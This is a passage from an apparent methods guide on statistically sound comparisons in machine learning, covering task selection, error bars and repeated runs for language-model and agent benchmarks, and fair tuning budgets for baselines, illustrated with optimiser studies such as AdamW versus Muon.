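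### Choosing the tasks

Corrections for multiple comparisons do not protect against a researcher who chooses the tasks after seeing the results. Suppose two methods are equally good and the researcher tests them on ten tasks. The new method counts as significantly better under a sign test if it wins at least nine, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. If the researcher instead tests on 12 tasks and leaves out up to two on which the new method lost, nine wins out of 12 are enough, and the chance rises to about 7 per cent.

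Researchers may favour a method unintentionally when choosing tasks. For example, they may drop a task because it seems badly designed, but have noticed the flaw only because the new method did poorly on it. Demšar simulated a milder bias by drawing sets of ten from 40 data sets, giving those that favoured one method a higher chance of selection. This can imitate a researcher who, before seeing any results, picks data sets to demonstrate a method's particular advantages.

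A whole field can share a biased choice of tasks. Patterson and colleagues cite work by Taïga and colleagues on Atari, where researchers had concentrated on games that are hard to explore and developed elaborate exploration methods for them. Across the full suite, simple random exploration did better than some of those methods. Results on the hard-exploration games alone could support a claim about such games, but not about Atari in general.

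Even a complete standard suite is not a random sample of tasks. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that researchers choose algorithms and settings partly because they do well on the benchmark, so a p-value computed on the same data sets is weak evidence about new ones. They treat the p-value as a description of the benchmark results. Results on tasks not used in development are better evidence of how a method will do on new tasks. In one early practice on Atari, researchers tuned hyperparameters on five games and kept them fixed for the full set of 57, although they could still have designed the method around all 57.

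The simplest safeguard is to fix the list of tasks before the first comparison and report the result on each. If some tasks must be dropped, the reasons should not depend on which method did best. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues used 108 of the 128 data sets in their archive and explained why they left out the other 20: fifteen had missing values or series of varying length, one had a class with a single training example, and four lacked published results for some of the classifiers.

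## Comparing language models and agents that answer at random

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token at random, favouring more likely tokens, so the same trained model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

If model A scores higher than model B on a benchmark, a researcher might claim that A is better on these questions, that A is better on questions of this kind, or that A's training method is better. Collecting more answers to each question can settle the first claim. The second also requires a large enough sample of questions. The third requires several separately trained models, because retraining adds its own variation, as an earlier section showed.

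*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines techniques that automatically revise an AI agent's instructions or software, and separates the variation they produce from luck in the agents' answers. It ran each technique several times and tested each resulting agent 8 or 16 times. Subtracting the variation between tests of the same agent from the variation between agents gives an estimate of the variation due to the technique. This estimate was above zero for 108 of 117 combinations of technique, benchmark and model. If repeated runs had produced equally good agents, only about half of the estimates would have been above zero.

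### How many questions, and how many answers to each?

Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model answers question i correctly, and suppose it answers each of m questions K times. The share of correct answers to question i varies around p<sub>i</sub> with variance p<sub>i</sub>(1−p<sub>i</sub>)/K. Averaging over m questions divides the mean of these variances by m. If the questions are themselves a random sample, the average of the p<sub>i</sub> also varies from sample to sample, with variance Var(p<sub>i</sub>)/m. The two parts add up:

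variance of the score = Var(p<sub>i</sub>)/m + mean(p<sub>i</sub>(1−p<sub>i</sub>))/(mK)

The first term is question noise and the second is answer noise. The table gives their standard deviations, in percentage points, for a benchmark with 30 questions, Var(p<sub>i</sub>) = 0.08 and mean p<sub>i</sub>(1−p<sub>i</sub>) = 0.15.

| Answers per question | Answer noise | Question noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
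| 1 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Answer noise is the only source of error in a claim about these 30 questions, so the researcher can make the claim as precise as needed by collecting more answers. A claim about new questions also has error from the choice of questions, which keeps its total error above 5.2 points however many times the 30 questions are repeated. Asking 300 different questions once each takes as many answers as asking 30 questions ten times each, but the error is 2.8 points instead of 5.6. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that, for variants of a coding task and a fixed budget, one attempt at each of many variants gives the smallest variance.

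A researcher can estimate the standard error for new questions by averaging the scores of the K answers to each of the m questions, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by √m. A common mistake is to treat all mK answers as independent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling the 400 attempts gave 2.5.

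The pooled formula also gives the wrong standard error for a claim about the same tasks, but here it is too large. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions and succeeded in 19.5 per cent of attempts. It failed all eight attempts at 83 tasks and succeeded in all eight at another 10, so its results varied on only 35. For one session, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points. The true standard error for these tasks was about 1.0 points, and the same data imply about 3.0 for new tasks of this kind.

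### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. A model that misreads the passage may then get all its questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists use for data of this kind:

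SE<sub>clustered</sub>² = SE² + (1/m²) Σ (s<sub>i</sub> − s̄)(s<sub>j</sub> − s̄)

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller computed both errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks.

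| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The 9,622 questions in DROP are therefore worth only about 1,000 independent ones.

Clustered methods are unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a model on maths problems made by changing the details in a template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, 95 per cent intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole templates contained the true score 85 per cent of the time. For coding tasks from two software projects, such intervals contained it 53 per cent of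 the time. Qiu instead estimated the correlation within groups from other results, using the same model's answers to other templates for the maths problems and other systems' results on the same tasks for the coding benchmark. The resulting intervals contained the true score between 93 and 98 per cent of the time.

A shared grader causes a similar problem. When another language model grades the answers, the choice of that model and the wording of its instructions affect the scores on every question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53 to 70 per cent too small. Adding questions made the confidence intervals less reliable, because the intervals narrowed while the score still depended on the grader.

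### Comparing two models on the same questions

If models A and B answer the same questions, the researcher can pair their average scores on each question and calculate the standard error from the differences.

Suppose both models have the same variances as in the 30-question example, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between their success probabilities then has a variance of 2 × 0.08 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.016, and their combined answer noise has a variance of 0.30 with one answer per question. The table gives the standard error of the gap between the models, in percentage points.

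| Analysis | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| Paired | 10.3 | 3.9 |

With one answer per question, pairing reduces the error only a little, because randomness in the answers hides how similar the models are. With ten answers per question, pairing halves the error. Extra answers reduce the error more in a paired comparison than in a single model's score, because pairing removes most of the noise from the questions.

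Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that answer noise usually exceeded question noise in the paired differences across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On a set of 500 maths problems, question noise was typically less than half as large as answer noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with about 50 per cent accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired test with one answer per question. Pairing alone or averaging over many answers alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

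Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1−p)/m). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, a model with 60 per cent accuracy has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points could be due to chance.

Miller calculates that a comparison needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap 80 per cent of the time, assuming no answer noise, success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' probabilities. These assumptions give a variance of 1/12, but the calculation uses 1/9. The correct number is about 727, which is still far more than many benchmarks have.

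A paired comparison needs each model's result on every question, which leaderboards often leave out. Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that a mixed-effects model with random effects for questions extends Miller's paired and clustered standard errors to comparisons of more than two language models.

### When the benchmark is small

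A 95 per cent interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which assumes that the score is approximately normally distributed. This assumption fails on small benchmarks. If a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, the interval runs from 85 to 105 per cent. If it answers all 20 correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that the model can never make a mistake.

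Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

They recommend two alternatives for independent questions with one answer each. The *Wilson interval* calculates the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of from the observed score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84 to 100 per cent. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely gives nearly the same range. For grouped questions and paired comparisons, only Bayesian methods that modelled the grouping or pairing had good coverage at every size they tried.

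Miller's simpler formulas are adequate when there are thousands of questions, as Bowyer and colleagues accept. With 100 questions the shortfall is modest, and ignoring groups can do much more harm.

### Temperature 0 does not make agents repeatable

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the likeliest token, so in theory its answer never changes. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance p<sub>i</sub> of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Then Var(p<sub>i</sub>) is 1/12, and the answer noise, which is the mean of p<sub>i</sub>(1−p<sub>i</sub>), is 1/6. At temperature 0, each chance above one half becomes 1 and each chance below becomes 0. The answer noise disappears, but Var(p<sub>i</sub>) triples to 1/4, so the total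 stays the same and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. When the answer is a single token, it is better to record the probability the model gives to the correct one.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove the randomness in practice either. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested six *agents*, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as file search. Each agent combined one of three models with one of two *scaffolds*, the programs that run the tools and return the results to the model. Each agent attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times at the model's usual temperature and ten times at temperature 0. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

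| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Someone who ran each agent once could easily mistake this variation for a 2- or 3-point improvement. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation, although ten runs are too few to show an increase. It did change how many tasks the agents solved, lowering DeepSWE-preview's success rate by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

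A language model's output still varies between runs at temperature 0 because of rounding, just as training results vary with a fixed seed. When the model is run, the rounding can also depend on how many requests the processor handles together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model selects. An agent's tools can also return different results from one run to the next.

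A single changed token can affect everything after it, because the model bases each token on all the text so far. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, two attempts at a task typically first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django splits lists into pages. Two attempts at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to "search for" the relevant code and the other with a plan to "check" it. The first attempt searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

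Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences. This is plausible, but early divergence alone doesn't prove it, because two runs that take different routes can still both succeed or both fail. On most of its tasks, the small coding agent described earlier had the same outcome in all eight attempts.

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, averaging ten runs reduces the error to about 0.5 points on these tasks, but the table implies an error of about 1.6 points on similar new tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead uses 52 runs of each coding agent on a single task, which measures the variation between runs on that task well but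 not the variation between tasks.

Interaction with other agents adds more noise. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had language models play strategic games against each other in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*. The share of differences they could detect levelled off only at about 150 repetitions, whereas about five are often enough to stabilise ordinary question-and-answer tests. They then compared methods that learn which model to use, but ran each method once per match-up, for 300 rounds. Those rounds are not independent tests of a method, because its later choices depend on its earlier results.

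### Average, at-least-once and every-time success

Repeated attempts allow three measures of success, each averaged over tasks. *Pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If a single attempt at task i succeeds with probability p<sub>i</sub>, these chances are p<sub>i</sub>, 1 − (1−p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>k</sup> and p<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>.

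The measures can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 60 per cent chance on every task. B has the higher average success rate, 60 per cent against 50, and in five attempts at each task it solves about 99 per cent of tasks at least once. But it solves only about 8 per cent of them all five times, while A still solves 50 per cent.

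Bjarnason and colleagues found a milder case on R2E-Gym, where DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on average and Devstral-2 at temperature 0 solved 35.4 per cent. With five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9 per cent at least once and Devstral-2 solved 60.3 per cent.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly the same average success rates, 58.3 and 57.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts for 46.9 per cent of tasks, second only to Claude Opus 5, compared with 17.6 per cent for Kimi-K3. But Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 per cent of tasks at least once, more than any other model.

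The more consistent model also had the larger standard error, 2.0 points against 1.6. An agent that nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others has a large Var(p<sub>i</sub>). Its average depends more on which tasks the benchmark contains, so a wide error bar does not show that the agent is unreliable.

The choice of measure also affects what a training method seems to achieve. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on the same benchmark before and after reinforcement learning, which raised its average from 51.7 to 60.8 per cent. The difference was no longer significant when they measured the share of tasks solved at least once in 5 or 20 attempts. They suggest that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. That fits the results, but the original model solved 89 per cent of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, which left little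 room for improvement. Comparing one trained model with its predecessor also can't show how much the gain would vary if the training were repeated.

Raising an observed success rate to the power k overestimates, on average, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on a task succeeds five times in a row 3.1 per cent of the time, but this calculation, based on ten attempts, gives 6.7 per cent on average. The standard unbiased method takes every possible set of k attempts from the K observed and counts the share in which all succeeded or the share in which at least one did, depending on the measure.

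At-least-once success is useful when someone can recognise a correct result, for instance by running reliable tests on a program. Without such a check, a user cannot tell which of 20 attempts to keep. Every-time success is more relevant for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

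## Giving the baseline a fair share of tuning

Researchers usually try many settings for their own method and far fewer for the baseline. This alone can make the new method win.

Suppose methods A and B are identical. The scores of their configurations (complete sets of hyperparameter values) follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher tries 100 random configurations of A and 5 of B, and keeps the best of each. The table shows how far above the mean the best score is on average, in standard deviations.

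| Configurations tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 0 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

On average, A will lead by 1.35 standard deviations, or 2.7 points. It will win 95 per cent of the time, because each of the 105 configurations is equally likely to be the best and 100 of them belong to A. Retraining each method's best configuration with new seeds would confirm the lead, since A did end up with better settings. The researcher would be wrong to credit the method for that lead, because it came from A's larger search.

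Reporting a score on the data used to choose the configuration causes a separate error. Suppose the true quality of configurations has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a small validation set adds measurement error with the same standard deviation. The best of 100 configurations will score about 3.5 points above the mean on the validation set, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 points above, because choosing the highest score favours configurations that got lucky. For the best of five, the figures are 1.6 and 0.8. A fresh test set removes the luck from both scores, but the method tuned with 100 configurations still leads the one tuned with five by about 1 point because it had more chances to find good settings.

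Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, guarded against both errors. They compared two *optimisers*, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. One was AdamW, the usual choice for language models, and the other was the newer Muon. For each optimiser on each task, they tried 23 configurations with one seed, chose the one that did best on validation data, and trained it again with five new seeds. They fixed every choice before using the test set.

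### What counts as an equal budget

Comparing two methods at the same settings is unfair because their best settings can differ. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while a similar optimiser, Lion, needed about 0.6. (Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step.) Each method therefore needs its own search for good settings, and the researcher has to decide what the searches should have in common.

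| What is equal | Claim it supports | How a researcher could favour method A |
|---|---|---|
| Number of configurations tried | A is better after n trials from these ranges | Search A only near settings already known to work |
| Computation | A is better for a given number of processor-hours | Use a slow implementation of B |
| Quality of the search ranges | A is better when both searches cover good settings | Choose A's ranges after seeing results, and B's from an old paper |
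| Expert effort | A is better in skilled hands | Leave months of development out of A's total |
| No tuning at all | A is better with its default settings | Tune A on the benchmark and call the result its defaults |

An equal number of trials is the easiest budget to check, but it does little to guarantee a fair comparison. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) points out that any method is quick to tune if its search range is small enough. A method with seven hyperparameters also has many more combinations to cover than one with three. The search procedure matters too. In one experiment in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language model chose the settings for training another model and reached a validation loss of 0.9780 on its tenth trial, while a standard automatic search got no lower than 0.9808 in 30 trials. Each procedure was run only once, but the result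 shows why the baseline and the new method should be tuned with the same procedure.

Equal computation is closer to what users care about, but the result then depends on the quality of the code. Akhtar and colleagues trained two small language models and two image classifiers. With equal training data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, Muon kept its lead on images, but AdamW did better on language, by 3 to 7 per cent of the average loss over the run. In the Muon code they used, the optimiser's own calculations took more than half of the training time. *DMuon* (2026) describes an implementation for many processors whose time per step is within a few per cent of AdamW's, which could reverse the result on language. Akhtar and colleagues also chose every configuration for its performance with equal data, so neither optimiser was tuned for the time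 limit.

Sometimes a researcher has only the published results and running time of the older algorithm. Arza, Ceberio and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fair Comparison of Optimization Algorithms in Different Machines*, convert that time t<sub>1</sub> into an equivalent time on the new machine:

t<sub>2</sub> = t<sub>1</sub> × γ × (3223.49 − s<sub>2</sub>)/(3223.49 − s<sub>1</sub>)

Here s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the two processors' scores on a public speed test. If the old processor scores 2,000 and the new one 2,500, then 100 seconds on the old machine correspond to 59 on the new one. Setting γ below 1 shortens the time further, so that the new algorithm rarely gets more than its fair share of computation, and a modified sign test accounts for the remaining risk. The formula is based on data from eight ordinary processors and does not apply to neural-network training on graphics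 processors.

The quality of the search ranges and the effort of experts are harder to equalise, because neither has a unit. The AlgoPerf benchmark for training algorithms, described in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), partly solves this by letting people enter their own methods. Under one set of rules, each entrant supplies one search range for all tasks, and the organisers try several configurations from it. Entrants therefore have good reason to choose good ranges. Under the other rules, each entry uses a single configuration for all nine tasks, which include image classification, speech recognition and translation.

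Kasimbeg and colleagues measured how much this restriction matters by trying 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on every task. A score of 2 means training reached its target in half the allowed time.

| Optimiser | Hyperparameters searched | Best configuration for each task | Best single configuration | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 5 | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47.0% |
| NAdamW (a variant of AdamW) | 3 | 1.51 | 0.99 | 65.5% |
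| AdEMAMix | 7 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 41.5% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61.4% |

Muon is clearly the fastest when the optimisers are tuned for each task, but NAdamW is slightly ahead when each uses a single configuration for all nine tasks. These single configurations would probably do worse on a new task, because Kasimbeg and colleagues picked them using results on these nine.

### Tuning curves

Since the winner can depend on the budget, a paper can report results for many budgets. A *tuning curve* gives the expected best validation score after n trials, for every n up to the number of trials run. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Show Your Work* how to compute it from a single random search, without extra training.

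Let F(y) be the probability that a random configuration scores at most y. The best of n independent configurations scores at most y only if all n do, which has probability F(y)<sup>n</sup>. Suppose the search produced B scores. Sort them from lowest to highest, v<sub>(1)</sub> to v<sub>(B)</sub>, and estimate F at the i-th score as i/B. The probability that v<sub>(i)</sub> is the best of n is then the difference between two neighbouring values, and the expected best score is

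Σ v<sub>(i)</sub> [(i/B)<sup>n</sup> − ((i−1)/B)<sup>n</sup>]

For the four scores 60, 70, 78 and 80, the weights at n = 2 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best of two trials is 76.25. The next table gives the whole curve and a corrected version.

| Trials, n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 72.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| Corrected formula | 72.0 | 77.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

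The original formula treats the n trials as draws with replacement, so the same configuration can come up twice. Tang and colleagues showed in 2020 that this makes the estimate too low on average. They corrected it by drawing without replacement, which replaces (i/B)<sup>n</sup> with the share of all sets of n scores that have no score above v<sub>(i)</sub>. For n = 2, the corrected estimate is the average of the higher score in each of the six possible pairs.

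The corrected formula is unbiased but less stable. At n = B it equals the highest score found, so one lucky trial determines it. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) ran 100 trials of each of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of those trials and compared the ends of the two curves. The corrected formula ranked the wrong classifier higher more often than the original did. In simulations, the original formula was also closer to the true value on average, and they recommend it. With either formula, the curve is safest to read well short of its right-hand end.

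In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues found several cases where the best method depended on the tuning budget. For sorting film reviews into five grades, logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than a neural network with fewer than 10 trials, but lower with more. They also re-examined a published finding that a text classifier does better when it uses a pretrained language model unchanged than when it trains that model further. This held for budgets between about six hours and a day. With ten days, further training was better, and with less than two hours, using no language model was best.

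Muon and AdamW also differ in how much they gain from extra trials. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how far the best of n randomly chosen candidates would fall short of the best of all 23. With one candidate, the expected shortfall was 13.7 per cent for Muon and 7.5 per cent for AdamW. With ten, it was 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. In these searches, almost all the benefit of tuning came from the first few trials, so if the competing method gets 23 trials, a baseline with one or two is at a much greater disadvantage than a baseline with ten.

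A tuning curve is an estimate from a limited number of trials. Lourie and colleagues drew two samples of 25 trials from the same searches for two text classifiers. In one sample, the second classifier overtook the first after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the formula used to estimate the curve, and in the other sample it never did. The ordinary bootstrap cannot give a reliable error band for the right-hand end of the curve, because a resample never contains a score higher than the best one observed.

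Their solution starts with a band that contains the whole of F with a chosen probability. They raise the edges of that band to the power n to get a band for the best of n trials, and read the median from it instead of the mean. The result is exact for any continuous distribution of scores if the search is random. They call the evidence for a difference strong if the two methods' bands are separate over a good part of the curve. With 48 trials each and 80 per cent bands, the evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 improved on its predecessor was strong by this test at every budget.

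These bands need about 6.25 × k trials to cover the first k points of the curve with 80 per cent confidence, so 48 trials cover only the first eight points. Beyond that, the data cannot rule out a rare configuration that does far better. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) extends the bands past the last trial by assuming that scores vary in a simple, roughly quadratic way around the best settings. The extended bands are far more useful if that assumption holds, but it is hard to check with a short search.

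### What happened when researchers retuned old methods

Several well-known studies gave older methods the tuning they had lacked. In 2018, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997, for predicting the next word in news text. It reached a perplexity of 58.3 (lower is better) with 24 million weights. A newer design, found by automated search, had a published perplexity of 62.4 with 54 million weights.

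In the same year, Lucic and colleagues compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network, an image generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. They tried 100 random configurations of each on every data set and found no variant that consistently beat the version from the original 2014 paper. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommender systems from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Fairly simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often outperformed six of those seven.

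Poor tuning can also mislead a field on questions other than which method is best. Lourie and colleagues cite the belief that language models should grow faster than the amount of text used to train them. Researchers abandoned that belief in 2022 after experiments with better settings.

### Optimisers for language models

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, takes so much computation that a faster optimiser would be very valuable. AdamW has long been the standard, but many papers have reported rivals that were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues suspected that these papers had tuned AdamW poorly. Many of the papers had used settings from GPT-3's published recipe, which dates from 2020. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most rivals had claimed.

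They therefore tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers in the same way. Starting from settings close to those in each optimiser's original paper, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change helped. In one example, a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and smaller batches lowered it to 3.263.

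The full procedure was feasible for six combinations of model size and training length. For another six, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. They then fitted curves to the best values to predict settings for a model with 1.2 billion weights. A full search for AdamW at that size improved on the predicted settings by no more than 0.003.

The table compares the original claims with their results. A speedup of 1.3 means that AdamW needs 1.3 times as much text to reach the same loss.

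| Optimiser | Claimed speedup over AdamW | After retuning, up to 520 million weights | After retuning, 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | None of note | – |
| MARS | 2 | Under 1.2 on average | – |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | Under 1.2 on average | – |
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 | About 1.1 |
| SOAP | 1.4 | About 1.3 | About 1.1 |

Muon and SOAP, which did best, adjust each matrix of weights as a whole, whereas AdamW adjusts every weight separately. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in any setting. The claim for SOAP held up best, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately. In models with 1.2 billion weights, the remaining speedup no longer improved results on reading and reasoning tasks.

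Varying one hyperparameter at a time can miss a better combination when two of them interact, as the learning rate and weight decay do. The search also stopped when it found no further improvement, not after a fixed number of trials, so the methods were tuned equally thoroughly but not with equal computation. Neither weakness could easily explain the gap between the claimed speedup of 2 times and the measured speedup of 1.1 to 1.3 times.

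Careful retuning has not produced a single ranking. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU hours. At 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS did best, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, because Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with small batches, which suit optimisers that average out noise. Wen and colleagues also searched higher learning rates at large scale and tuned a separate learning rate for the part of the network that Muon does not handle. Both studies are reasonable, so anyone claiming that one optimiser is best needs to state the batch size and the length of training.

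It is also unclear whether the advantage disappears as models grow. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. But Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with up to 72 billion weights at Nvidia and found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. The advantage was clearest with very large batches, where AdamW's results deteriorated. This is strong evidence that the newer optimisers help at scale, but it does not show by how much they would beat a fully tuned AdamW. Khona and colleagues set the learning rates so that every optimiser changed the weights by the same typical amount per step. This takes less compute than separate searches, but the resulting rate may not be equally good for each optimiser.

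Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much of one claimed improvement was due to tuning. The proposed method makes Muon's weight decay fade during training, while the baseline keeps it constant. Earlier comparisons usually gave both versions the same learning rate and weight decay. Using very small models, Xin first compared the versions this way, then tuned the two settings together for each one.

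| | Shared settings | Each version tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in loss, bits per byte | 0.035 | 0.0026 |
| Equivalent saving in computation | 1.52 times | 1.03 times |

The shared weight decay was too strong for both versions, but it hurt the baseline more because the baseline's decay never decreased. Tuning removed more than 90 per cent of the gap. The remaining gap appeared with all four seeds and had a 95 per cent interval from 0.0018 to 0.0034. Xin had decided in advance that a gap below 0.002 would not matter in practice. The interval includes such gaps, so the result does not show whether the improvement is useful.

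In a simpler search that varied only weight decay, the share of the gap that remained after tuning rose from 10 to 21 per cent as the models became eight times larger. This trend is based on three sizes, two of them with one seed per setting, and some of the best settings lay outside the range Xin tried. Xin also predicted the best settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones. The predicted settings would have raised the loss by 0.0014 for the baseline and 0.0020 for the new version, while the gap between the two after tuning was 0.0051. When the expected improvement is this small, researchers need to tune both methods at the model size they make claims about.

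### Which baselines to include

A good comparison usually needs a trivial baseline, a strong current method, and a version of the new method without its new part.

A trivial baseline shows how much of a score requires no learning. If 95 per cent of patients do not have a disease, a program that always answers "no" is 95 per cent accurate. *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reviewed 121 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2017 and found that 91 per cent did not report such a baseline, while only 55 per cent reported a state-of-the-art one. The omission matters when readers do not know what guessing would score, as is often the case with an unfamiliar data set or measure. For a search method, the trivial baseline is random search, which can be hard to beat. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (Menzies and Lustosa, 2024) reports that trying about 50 random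 software configurations could find a better one than more structured methods did.

The strong baseline should be the best current version of the competing method, which may not be the best-known version. *Spectral Allocation* (2026), which proposes an improvement to Muon, uses Scion, a later refinement of Muon, as its baseline because Scion is more stable and performs better. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Wen and colleagues found that at 1.2 billion weights, Muon and SOAP were still faster than AdamW, but no longer significantly faster than NAdamW, which makes only a small change to AdamW's formula. The strong baseline also needs thorough tuning. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings to tune for AdamW, including the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay, batch size and numerical precision.

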